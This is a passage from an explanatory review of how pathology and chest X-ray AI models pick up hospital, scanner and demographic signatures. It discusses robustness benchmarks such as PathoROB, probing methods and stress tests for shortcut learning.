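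The link between hospital and ancestry can also affect survival predictions. Black women with breast cancer have worse outcomes partly because of delayed or inadequate treatment. A network that recognises their hospitals could make the effects of poorer care look like a property of the tumour.

### Large pretrained pathology models

Many developers now start from a *foundation model*, a large network that has learned general patterns from a huge number of unlabeled tissue patches. The model turns each patch into a list of numbers, called features, and developers train a small classifier on these. Any hospital signature in the features is then available to every diagnostic tool built on them.

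de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on 2,000 patches from TCGA, covering five cancers and five medical centres. Simple classifiers using the features identified the centre for 93% to 99% of patches, but the cancer for only 69% to 83%. Each slide supplied ten patches, and the paper describes no step to keep them in the same fold, so some of this accuracy may come from recognising the slide. That cannot explain the gap, however, because recognising a slide would reveal its cancer as well as its centre.

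They also examined the mistakes of a classifier that gives each patch the most common label among its nearest neighbours, the patches with the most similar features. When it chose the wrong cancer, they checked which centres the neighbours with that wrong label came from. By chance, 20% should have come from the same centre as the misclassified patch, but for a model called Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did.

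### The robustness index and PathoROB

de Jong and colleagues summarised this with a *robustness index*. They took each patch's 50 nearest neighbours and divided the number with the same cancer by the number from the same centre. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. The weakness of this ratio is that neighbours with both the same cancer and the same centre count on both sides and pull it towards 1.

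PathoROB, a public benchmark that Jonah Kömen, de Jong and colleagues published in 2026, uses a revised index without those neighbours:

robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours from another hospital with the same tissue class, and OS is the number from the same hospital with a different class. The benchmark sums each count over all patches before dividing. An index of 1 means every informative neighbour shares the tissue class, and 0 means every one shares the hospital.

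For example, suppose a tumour patch from hospital A has 11 nearest neighbours. Six are tumour patches from A, two are tumour patches from B and three are healthy patches from A. The old index is (6 + 2)/(6 + 3) = 0.89, but the new one is 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4.

PathoROB has about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that helped develop it. Its datasets cover breast cancer in lymph nodes (Camelyon), several cancers from TCGA, and tissue from the oesophagus. Classifiers using features from 20 foundation models identified the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the models' average robustness index ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. The index tended to be higher for models trained on more data (a correlation of 0.69).

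Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, ran the benchmark on ten models, including these:

| Model | TCGA | Camelyon | Oesophagus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.838 | 0.862 | 0.959 | 0.886 |
| Virchow2 | 0.822 | 0.799 | 0.954 | 0.858 |
| UNI2-h | 0.803 | 0.544 | 0.923 | 0.757 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.737 | 0.382 | 0.746 | 0.622 |
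| Phikon-v2 | 0.619 | 0.019 | 0.768 | 0.469 |

The models differ most on Camelyon, where the scanner seems to account for much of the hospital signature. Three of the five Dutch hospitals used the same scanner model, and Phikon-v2's features for their patches formed a single cluster. The other two hospitals each used a different scanner, and the features for their patches formed separate clusters.

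Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found a weakness in the revised index too. On Camelyon, most patches' 11 nearest neighbours all came from the same hospital and showed the same tissue class, so they contributed nothing to the index. Depending on the model, the score rested on only 10% to 46% of the patches. The researchers therefore propose searching further out, until each patch has five neighbours of each informative kind, and comparing their average distances:

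margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

A positive margin means that a patch is closer to patches of the same tissue from another hospital than to patches of different tissue from its own hospital. Virchow2's median margin on Camelyon was 0.20, so a typical patch was 1.5 times as far from the different-tissue patches as from the same-tissue ones. But the margin was zero or negative for 13% of patches with Virchow2 and 99% with Hibou-L, the worst model.

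The new measure ranks the models in almost the same order as the index (a correlation of 0.95), so its main advantage is that it shows which patches are vulnerable. Grisi and colleagues also scored a network trained only on everyday photographs. This network's index on Camelyon was 0.561, higher than those of 12 of the 20 pathology models, although it was slightly worse at recognising tumours. Training on many slides can evidently teach a model a lot about laboratories as well as tissue.

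### From features to diagnoses

A model with a low index can still diagnose accurately. Phikon-v2 scored close to 0 on Camelyon, yet its nearest neighbours identified tumours with 95% accuracy, because PathoROB includes equal numbers of tumour and healthy patches from each hospital. When the training data lack that balance, a classifier can learn to use the hospital to predict the diagnosis. BIFOLD describes a classifier that confidently called a clearly malignant patch normal because it came from a hospital the classifier associated with healthy tissue.

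Grisi and colleagues measured this effect by training classifiers on increasingly lopsided data and testing them on balanced data. Models with higher margins lost less accuracy, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 across the three datasets. The correlations were weaker at hospitals not in the training data (0.64 to 0.85), perhaps because unfamiliar slides also lower accuracy for other reasons.

The same problem affects predictions for whole slides, which combine the features of many patches. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested six foundation models on four datasets, each with slides from two hospitals. They varied the strength of the link between hospital and diagnosis, measured by Cramér's V, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when each hospital supplies only one diagnosis. If the hospitals supply equal numbers of slides and the diagnoses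 are equally common, V is the difference between the hospitals' disease rates. Accuracy on balanced test slides generally fell as V rose in the training data.

CONCH and KEEP, two models trained on both images and text, were the most robust on TCGA breast cancer, which fits BIFOLD's report that such models did well on PathoROB. But KEEP's average balanced accuracy on the Camelyon slides was only 55% to 58% (chance is 50%), so training with text does not guarantee robustness.

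### Corrections and their costs

According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, Kömen and colleagues corrected the slides' colours and then the features, but even the combination did not eliminate the loss of accuracy. Carretero and colleagues applied ComBat, the method that brain researchers use on their measurements, to the features. ComBat lowered the combined score for accuracy and robustness in 34 of 48 tests and raised it in 14. It helped in nine of the 12 tests on Camelyon but only one of the 12 on TCGA breast cancer. As with brain volumes, the correction may have removed signs of disease along with the hospital's signature.

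Retraining the foundation model itself has worked better. Filiot and colleagues, mostly at the company Waiv, fine-tuned ten models and raised their average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2's index rose from 0.47 to 0.81. They report no trade-off with accuracy, and most scores on other benchmarks improved, but H0-mini got slightly worse at classifying patches, and UNI2-h's accuracy with a simple classifier fell from 86.3% to 85.5%. The paper does not describe how the fine-tuning works, so other researchers cannot reproduce it.

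*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* describes SPECTRA, an open alternative trained on a public collection called PLISM. PLISM is the tissue equivalent of a travelling-subjects dataset. It contains neighbouring slices of the same 46 kinds of tissue, stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven machines. Software has aligned the resulting 91 images, so each of 16,278 locations appears in all of them.

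During training, the model is given a tile from one image and must pick out the tile that shows the same location from 900 tiles of another image. All 900 have the same stain and scanner, so recognising the stain or scanner cannot help it find the match. Training pulls the features of matching tiles together and pushes those of non-matching tiles apart.

SPECTRA raised the PathoROB index by 0.05 to 0.37 in all seven models tested. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same index to choose which version of each model to keep. But all seven models also improved on a separate set of 38 slide-classification tasks that played no part in that choice. On TCGA, the share of neighbours with the same tissue class fell slightly in every model, by 0.01 to 0.03.

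Calibration also got worse for several models, meaning their predicted probabilities matched the true rates less closely. The SPECTRA paper cites a study that scanned the same slides on different scanners. In that study, the AUC hardly changed but calibration did, so a change of scanner could move a patient across the cut-off for treatment.

Some models may need less correction. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours under controlled changes in stain and scanner. Several foundation models performed well despite these changes, especially when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. Newer foundation models may also be more robust before any correction. *Atlas 2* (2026) reports the best combination of accuracy and robustness so far, although Aignostics, the company that developed the model, also helped create PathoROB.

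## Whether a diagnostic model uses the acquisition information it contains

Simple classifiers can identify the hospital from the features of pathology foundation models about nine times out of ten, but a diagnosis based on those features may not depend on the hospital. Such a probe, like a site classifier, shows only that the acquisition signature is present, and the review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns that this does not demonstrate a shortcut. To test whether the diagnosis depends on the signature, researchers have to change the signature without changing the patient's anatomy or disease, and see whether the diagnosis changes.

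### Present but unused

In an invented example, the last layer of a diagnostic model receives two features, h₁ and h₂. Let d be 1 for a diseased patient and 0 for a healthy one, and let m be 1 for machine A and 0 for machine B. The earlier layers produce:

h₁ = d + m

h₂ = d − m

The last layer adds the two features to get its diagnosis score, and a probe subtracts one from the other:

diagnosis score = h₁ + h₂ = 2d

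probe score = h₁ − h₂ = 2m

The probe identifies the machine perfectly from the same two features that are used for the diagnosis. But moving a patient from machine B to machine A raises h₁ by 1 and lowers h₂ by 1, so the diagnosis score stays the same.

Now suppose that disease was more common on machine A in the training data, and the last layer learned to give h₂ only half as much weight:

diagnosis score = h₁ + 0.5 × h₂ = 1.5d + 0.5m

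The same patient now scores 0.5 higher on machine A. Only the weights of the last layer have changed, not the features, so the probe is exactly as accurate as before and cannot distinguish the two models.

A failed probe does not prove that the information is absent either. Suppose a feature is always 0 on images from machine B, and is +1 or −1 equally often on images from machine A. A linear probe can only rank images by the feature's value, so its AUC is 0.5. Squaring the feature would identify the machine perfectly. The diagnosis could also depend on the machine. If the model flags every image where the feature is above 0.5, it flags half the images from A and none from B.

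This happens in real models too. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, subtracted the part of the models' features that a linear formula could predict from the patient's sex. A small neural network trained on what remained still identified sex with an AUC of 0.97.

### Baselines for a probe

Researchers who study language models have used probes for longer, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews what they learned. A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. One baseline is a probe on the same network with random weights, whose features often contain a surprising amount of information. Another is a probe trained on randomly assigned labels, which can score well only by memorising examples. Complex probes memorise more easily, but simple ones can miss information stored in a complicated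 form.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found that language models encode properties of a sentence that they do not need for their task, even when those properties occur as random noise in the training data. For scanners, the equivalent control is to train a diagnostic model on images from one machine and then probe it with images from several. If the probe can tell the machines apart, the model cannot have learned the differences between them as clues to disease.

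Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, used controls like these to study race. They trained networks to detect 14 conditions on CheXpert, froze them, and trained a probe on each to identify the patient's self-reported race. These are the probes' AUCs for distinguishing each group from the others:

| What the network had learned before probing | White | Asian | Black |
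|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detection, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The probe predicted race as well from a network that had never seen an X-ray as it did from the disease detectors. Its success therefore does not show that learning to detect disease taught the detectors to recognise race. A linear probe can miss information that is present, so Glocker and colleagues overstate its sensitivity when they compare it to a medical test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity.

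### Resampling the test set and inspecting the features

Glocker and colleagues then examined the detectors' errors. With a single cut-off chosen to give 20% false positives overall, the detectors wrongly gave the label "no finding" to 23% of Black patients' images that did show something in CheXpert and 25% in MIMIC-CXR. When the researchers drew new test sets from the same images so that the racial groups were equally large and had similar ages and disease rates, the figures fell to 20% and 21%. Most of the gap therefore seems to have come from the makeup of the original test sets.

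Resampling did not remove the gap for fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion). The CheXpert detector caught 71% of effusions in Black patients and 77% in White patients before resampling, and 72% and 78% after. The remaining gap could come from a shortcut or from errors in the labels, which resampling cannot correct. Like the matched hip test, resampling adjusts only for variables in the records and needs patients of every relevant kind in every group. It can show that those variables account for a gap, but not which part of the image the model responded to.

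The researchers also examined the detector's internal features with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which features vary most. The main direction separated images with an effusion from those with no finding. Black and White patients did not differ significantly along it, and neither did men and women. In a second network, trained to predict disease, sex and race together, the first direction mainly separated patients by sex, the second by disease, and the third and fourth by race. Glocker and colleagues take this as a sign that the three predictions are largely unrelated.

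This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the method always produces directions at right angles to each other. Images with and without disease also differed significantly along the direction dominated by sex. A diagnosis can depend on any of the 1,024 features, including variation in them that is too small to show in the first four directions. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the detectors used race, but they warn that a weak link might not show in their plots. The detector's effusion scores differed significantly between Black and White patients.

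### Removing an attribute from the features

Kim and colleagues tested more directly whether diagnostic models use the information they contain. They took the features that six foundation models produced for 230,697 images from MIMIC-CXR. For each of 24 patient attributes, they removed the part of the features that a linear formula could predict from the attribute, retrained a simple classifier for each of ten chest findings, and measured how far its AUC fell.

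| Attribute | AUC of a probe for it | Average fall in AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The attribute that was easiest to read from the features made almost no difference to the diagnosis. How strongly an attribute was associated with a finding in the patients' records mattered more, and explained about half of the variation in these falls. If the same holds for acquisition, a hospital should start by comparing disease rates between its machines rather than training a scanner classifier.

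Because Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier after each removal, it could replace the lost information with other features. A small fall in performance therefore shows only that a retrained classifier could do without the attribute; the original may still have used it. A large fall can also mislead, because removing information about heart failure also removes real signs such as an enlarged heart.

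*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, by contrast, reports that disease models for X-rays, eye images and skin images all encode demographic attributes, and argues that this leads to unequal performance. The two results may be compatible. Kim and colleagues studied frozen general-purpose features, while the other study trained whole networks to detect disease, which gives a shortcut more opportunity to shape the features.

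### Varying how strongly a model encodes an attribute

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, strengthened and weakened an attribute instead of removing it, and measured whether the model's errors followed. Their main example was age in a network that detects effusions in the NIH chest X-rays:

1. They gave the network a second output, which predicts the patient's age from the same features as the diagnosis.
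2. They scaled the training signal that this output sends back to the shared features. A positive scale makes the features encode age more strongly, and a negative one pushes age out of them.
3. They trained five networks at each of 25 scales, 125 in all.
4. They froze each network and trained a new probe for age. The smaller the probe's error, the more strongly the network encodes age.
5. They measured how much each network's detection rate and false-alarm rate changed with the patient's age.
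6. They calculated the rank correlation between the results of steps 4 and 5, leaving out networks with an AUC below 0.8.

A negative correlation means that the errors depended less on age when the network encoded age less. Brown and colleagues repeated the test after discarding some training images to change the link between age and effusion:

| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without effusion | Rank correlation |
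|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.668 |
| Balanced | about 0 | 0.116 (not significant) |

Networks that encoded age about equally strongly, with a probe error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, used it very differently. A ten-year difference in age changed the odds of an alarm by about 1.6% after balanced training and by 47% after biased training. As in the two-feature example, the probe did not show how much a model used the information.

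Brown and colleagues also tested a skin-disease model whose accuracy for acne varied with age. Acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the model encoded age strongly. The correlation was −0.177 and not significant (p = 0.075), so they conclude that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. But −0.177 is not much weaker than the −0.224 that they count as a shortcut in the original X-ray data. They also calculated the p-values as if the networks were independent, although the networks shared training images and test patients.

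The method assumes that changing how strongly a network encodes age changes nothing else that affects its errors. But removing age information from the features may also remove signs of disease that become more common with age, which could itself change the errors. The test also evaluates a training procedure, since it requires training many new networks, so a hospital cannot use it on a finished model it has bought.

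### When the attribute is a scanner

Age can affect a person's risk of disease, so Brown and colleagues had to allow for legitimate uses of it. A scanner does not cause pneumonia, although it may indicate which patients the hospital considers urgent. If a model's diagnosis changes when only the scanner changes, the new diagnosis does not reflect a difference in the patient.

Researchers could adapt the method by replacing the age output with one that predicts the scanner, then comparing detection and false-alarm rates between scanners. They would need enough diseased and healthy patients on each scanner, which rules out collections whose COVID-19 images all came from one source. Image quality also complicates the comparison, because noise in a scanner's images can hide faint signs of disease and lower the detection rate even if the model has no shortcut.

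Removing scanner information from the features could also make them more similar across machines. That would narrow a gap caused by acquisition shift, and researchers would wrongly infer a shortcut from the test. To show that a model had learned to associate a machine with disease, they would also have to vary the disease rates on each machine in the training data, as Zech and colleagues did with hospitals.

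Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, propose a test for shortcuts based on which parts of an image a model uses. They rank image regions by their importance to three models: the one under test, one trained for the same diagnosis on balanced data, and one trained to predict the attribute suspected of being the shortcut. If the tested model's ranking resembles the attribute model's more than the balanced model's ranking can explain, they suspect a shortcut. They tried this on patients' sex in chest X-rays and brain MRI, and describe the evidence as correlational. Reliance on scanner information may be harder to detect this way because a scanner's traces can cover the whole image, and two models can use the same region for different reasons.

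The toolkit *SHORTKIT-ML* combines several kinds of shortcut test on image features. Running more than one test is sensible, but tests that share an assumption can all be wrong for the same reason.

### Estimating performance elsewhere from shuffled images

Ong Ly and colleagues used their shuffled-pixel networks to estimate how well a model would do at another hospital without any data from that hospital. They trained one network normally and another of the same design on shuffled data, then subtracted whatever the shuffled network had achieved above chance:

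estimated outside AUC = ordinary AUC − (shuffled AUC − 0.5)

The reasoning is that shuffling destroys anatomy, so anything the second network learns is probably a trace of acquisition that will not help elsewhere. They tested this on 13 datasets with 207,487 patients. These included heart tracings (ECGs), lung sounds and written discharge summaries, in which they shuffled the time points or the words and letters. These are some of the AUCs:

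| Training data | Own test data | Shuffled | Estimate | Measured outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, tested on NIH | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| CheXpert, tested on NIH | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT, scarring lung disease | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| ECGs | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Lung sounds | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Discharge summaries | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

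On average, the ordinary score was 0.20 higher than the score on outside data, while the estimate was 0.04 too low. But for CheXpert, the ordinary score was closer to the outside score than the estimate was. For ECGs, the estimate implied that the model would be almost useless elsewhere, but its AUC on outside data was 0.70. The lung-sound result is weak evidence, because the 95% interval for the outside score runs from 0.38 to 0.81.

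The main weakness is that the shuffled network is a separate network. Like a probe, it shows what information is available, not what the ordinary network used. If anatomy alone allows an AUC of 0.95 and the shuffled pixels allow 0.85, a network that used only anatomy could keep its 0.95 at a similar hospital, but the formula would predict 0.60. The prediction could also be too high for a model that relied on noise texture or the shape of a metal marker, because shuffling destroys both. Ong Ly and colleagues suggest other alterations for these cases, such as hiding the lungs.

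The networks trained on shuffled data had an average AUC of only 0.52 on shuffled data from outside, so almost nothing they had learned worked elsewhere. This supports the method, but a real sign of disease, such as whiter lungs, could also fail to work at a hospital whose software sets the brightness differently. The formula also does not account for differences in patients or labels, which can lower the outside score too. Its result is best treated as a warning that a score may be inflated, and it does not replace testing elsewhere.

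### Changing the scanner and watching the diagnosis

Researchers can test whether a model's output depends on the scanner by scanning the same tissue slide on different scanners. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) did this with three scanners and three models that grade prostate cancer. Most slides got the same grade on every scanner, and most of the others differed by one grade. Average agreement between scanners was 0.905 to 0.956, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and larger disagreements lower the score more.

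One of the three models was based on Virchow2, and de Jong and colleagues' tests showed that the medical centre could be identified from Virchow2's features. The scanner evidently had little effect on this model's grades. But rescanning a slide does not change its stain, so the three models' grades could still depend on which laboratory stained the slide.

Other diagnoses may be more sensitive. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) scanned 323 lung-cancer specimens on six devices to measure how much predictions of a mutation in the EGFR gene vary by device. *SCORPION* (2025) provides aligned images of 480 small tissue regions, each imaged by five scanners, so that researchers can run similar tests.

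Repeating X-rays only for research would expose patients to extra radiation, so some researchers generate the second image instead. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, trained a network to redraw an AP radiograph as a PA one of the same patient, or the reverse. They then trained ten effusion detectors on data with an increasingly strong link between view and effusion. Redrawing the view changed 11% of the predictions when there was no link and 47% when the link was strongest. The detectors' AUCs on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, which would not have clearly revealed their reliance on view.

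The 11% shows that some predictions change even without a shortcut, perhaps because the redrawing alters more than the view. A separate classifier's output matched the original effusion label on only 73% of redrawn images, compared with 81% to 83% after edits to the patient's sex or age. The steady rise from 11% to 47% is therefore better evidence than any single figure. The generator was also trained on ordinary hospital data. If it learned that AP patients tend to have more fluid, it might add fluid when it changes the view to AP, and a detector that correctly responded to the added fluid would appear to be using a shortcut.

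*RoentMod* (2025) uses edited radiographs to look for a different shortcut, in which a model trained on many findings uses one as a stand-in for another.

In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained pneumonia classifiers on PadChest images from one manufacturer and tested them on real images from another and on generated imitations. Results on the imitations correctly predicted whether each classifier's performance would rise or fall, and the predicted and real changes had a 0.93 correlation. Much of that correlation may come from the difference between the two directions of the switch, because performance fell when switching manufacturers in one direction and rose in the other. A measure based only on rank order was lower, at 0.49.

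In mammograms, the imitations predicted the direction of the change correctly in 96% of cases but underestimated its size. For one scanner, their average error was 0.031, hardly better than the 0.033 from simply adjusting the brightness curve. These classifiers had trained on a single manufacturer or scanner, so they could not have learned which machines' images showed disease more often. The comparison therefore tests how well generated images imitate acquisition shift, not whether they expose a shortcut. The generator had also trained on images from the target scanners, so a hospital could not use this method for a machine that has not yet produced images.

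## Building stress tests from what the classifiers reveal

Developers can train the same network twice on the same images and get two diagnostic models that score equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently on a new scanner. They therefore need a *stress test*, an evaluation built to reveal a specific weakness that the average score does not show. Scanner and site classifiers can help them decide which weaknesses to test for.

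### Why equally accurate models diverge

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Training usually starts from random values set by a number called the *seed*, so different seeds can lead to different models.

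They illustrate the problem with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is the number of days people stay infectious. Growth of 0.2 per day fits both β = 0.4 with D = 5 and β = 0.3 with D = 10. Early case counts can't distinguish the two, but in the model about 15% of the population is infectious at the peak in the first case and 30% in the second. Similarly, if a certain noise texture never occurs in a diagnostic network's training images, those images don't determine how the network should respond to it.

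D'Amour and colleagues tested this on a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions that differed only in the random seed for the last stage of training, then tested them on a type of camera that had supplied no training images. The ten AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.007) even after allowing for the new camera's smaller sample (287 images, compared with 3,712). Two of the versions had almost identical calibration on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly differed on the new one, where the same risk score corresponded to a different chance of disease in each version. The experiment covered only one new camera and ten networks, so it shows that such divergence can happen, but not how common it is.

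The kind of shortcut that Zech and colleagues studied raises the ordinary score, so training favors it whatever the seed. Retraining with another seed is therefore unlikely to help, and developers need different data or a different training method. With underspecification, several models can reach the same ordinary score but behave differently under other conditions. For example, if the imaging machine has no link to disease, responding to it does not raise a model's score, and the seed may determine whether the model does so. Developers can then use a stress test to choose among models with equal ordinary scores.

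Some models fall between these two cases. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 networks to predict kidney injury from hospital records, and all scored similarly on ordinary test data. The researchers then shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests that were not needed for the diagnosis. The scores fell and spread further apart, so all the networks relied somewhat on hospital routine, but to different degrees. In a preliminary test, a network trained without the time of day did equally well on the ordinary data, so developers could have removed that clue without lowering the score.

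### From a scanner classifier to a list of tests

Developers can turn the results of scanner and site classifiers into stress tests in five steps:

1. List the recorded facts about how each image was made, such as scanner model, department, view, protocol settings and date. Train a classifier to predict each one, and test it on other patients.
2. For each scanner, department or setting, count the diseased and healthy patients.
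3. Build stress tests for the variables that a classifier can predict and that are also associated with the diagnosis.
4. Train the diagnostic model several times with different seeds, and run every version through every test.
5. Report the uncertainty of each score, how much the scores vary between training runs, and the score of the worst group as well as the average.

Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, automated the first two steps in a method called G-AUDIT. Three of them work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. An earlier version, *Data AUDIT* (2023), found artificial marks that were almost invisible. G-AUDIT measures a variable's *detectability*, which is how well a network can predict it from the image, and its *utility*, which is how much it reveals about the diagnosis:

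utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Y is the diagnosis and A is the variable, such as the scanner. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 0 when the answer is certain and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely. Utility is how much knowing the scanner reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis. G-AUDIT also adjusts utility for chance.

Where the disease affects how the image looks, Drenkow and colleagues train separate predictors on diseased and healthy patients, as Compton and colleagues did with their probes. They applied the method to 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, some of them cancerous:

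| Variable | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The network could detect the original height and width even though the researchers had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions. Original size can indicate which camera or clinic produced the photograph, although it does not cause cancer. The network could also detect skin colour moderately well, but skin colour did not help predict the diagnosis, so using it as a shortcut would not have improved a model's predictions.

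To estimate how much harm a shortcut could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images. They varied how often the mark agreed with the diagnosis in the training data, then tested the models on images where it always indicated the wrong diagnosis. When the mark was as useful for predicting the diagnosis as year and image size were, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This drop is roughly an upper limit, because real traces are harder to detect than the mark and their link to disease rarely reverses completely.

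A doctor still has to judge whether a variable is a legitimate clue, because neither number measures this. A variable with low utility can still be unsafe. The retinal networks diverged on a new camera even though they could not have learned a link between that camera and disease. Developers should therefore test on images from at least one unfamiliar scanner, even if disease is equally common on all the familiar ones.

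### A worked example

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 chest X-rays from portable machines, 300 of them from diseased patients, and 1,000 from fixed machines, 50 of them from diseased patients. Knowing the machine type reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis from 0.669 to 0.584 bits, so machine type has a utility of 0.085 before adjustment for chance.

One model gives every portable image the same high score and every fixed image the same low score. Of the 350 diseased images, 300 are portable (p = 0.857), as are 700 of the 1,650 healthy ones (q = 0.424). By the formula for a hospital-only model, its AUC is (1 + 0.857 − 0.424)/2 = 0.72. A second model ignores the machine and detects disease equally well on both types, also with an AUC of 0.72. Because the two models have the same AUC on the ordinary test, telling them apart requires changing the disease rates among portable and fixed images.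 The table adds a third model, which ranks all portable images above all fixed ones and, within each type, ranks images as well as the second model does.

| What the model responds to | Original rates | Equal rates | Swapped rates | Within each machine type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portability only | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Disease only | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Portability first, then disease | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

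The third model has the best ordinary score, so a developer who looked only at that column would choose it. Within each machine type, it scores the same as the disease-only model. Its reliance on portability appears only when the test compares images from different machine types at different disease rates.

The hospital can build the new test sets from images it already has. To equalize disease rates, it draws 50 diseased and 700 healthy images from each machine type. To swap the rates, it combines all 50 diseased images from fixed machines with 117 healthy ones, and all 700 healthy images from portable machines with 37 diseased ones. The swapped set has only 87 diseased images, so the 95% interval around an AUC of 0.72 widens from about ±0.03 to ±0.06. Repeating the draw reduces some of the variation due to which images are selected, but the hospital still has only 50 diseased images from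 fixed machines.

A model's AUC can fall even if it has not learned a shortcut. The disease-only model stays at 0.72 because its scores mean the same thing on both machine types. If haze slightly raised the score of every portable image, that model's AUC would fall in the swapped set even though it had never learned that portable patients are sicker. The portable patients without the disease might also have other illnesses that resemble it. Matching the patients, as in the hip-fracture study, reduces the second problem.

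### Comparing the tests

Developers can choose between five kinds of test, which differ in what they hold constant:

| Test | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Score within each scanner | How well the model finds disease when the scanner gives no clue | Misses differences in scores between scanners |
| Equal or reversed disease rates | Whether the ranking depends on the usual link between scanner and disease | Patients may differ in other ways; every scanner needs both diseased and healthy patients |
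| Held-out scanner | How the model copes with unfamiliar images | Patients and labels may change along with the scanner |
| Repeat scans of the same patient | Whether the diagnosis changes with the scanner | Costly, and X-rays and CT add radiation |
| Simulated scanner change | The same question, for many more patients | The simulation may also change the anatomy or the disease |

A model that passes one of these tests may still fail another. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments with language models, a good result on one stress test usually predicted little about the others, unless two tests measured the same weakness. They also warn that averaging several models does not necessarily work better than carefully choosing one, because some of the averaged models may be bad at the task.

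To test a classifier on a held-out scanner, developers must keep all of that scanner's images out of training, as preserved-site cross-validation does with hospitals. They should also make the patients comparable to those in the original test set. When Stammel and colleagues tested pneumonia classifiers on another manufacturer's images, they sampled those images to match the original test set in pneumonia rate and age. Matching leaves fewer images, but differences in pneumonia rate or age can then no longer explain a change in the score.

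Scanning the same people on different machines is the most direct way to separate the effects of the patient from those of the machine. If these travelling subjects are all healthy, however, their scans could show only that a new machine causes a model to raise false alarms, not that it causes the model to miss disease.

### Checking a simulated scanner change

Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning*, built a generator that redraws an image as if it came from another scanner. Researchers call the result a *counterfactual*. The generator works in three steps:

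1. It converts the image into a code that should describe everything except the scanner.
2. It replaces the scanner's label with that of another scanner.
3. It turns the unchanged code and the new label back into an image.

The researchers redrew the images to train networks to ignore scanners, but the images can also be used for a stress test. They checked the generator with a scanner classifier trained on real images. The classifier identified the intended scanner for 94% of the redrawn chest X-rays from PadChest and 77% of the redrawn mammograms from the American EMBED collection. The mammograms were harder because over 90% of the real ones came from a single scanner model.

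If the classifier still recognises the original scanner in the redrawn images, the generator has not fully changed them, so a stable diagnosis would be little reassurance. An average success rate can also hide failures on rare scanners, so developers should check each scanner separately.

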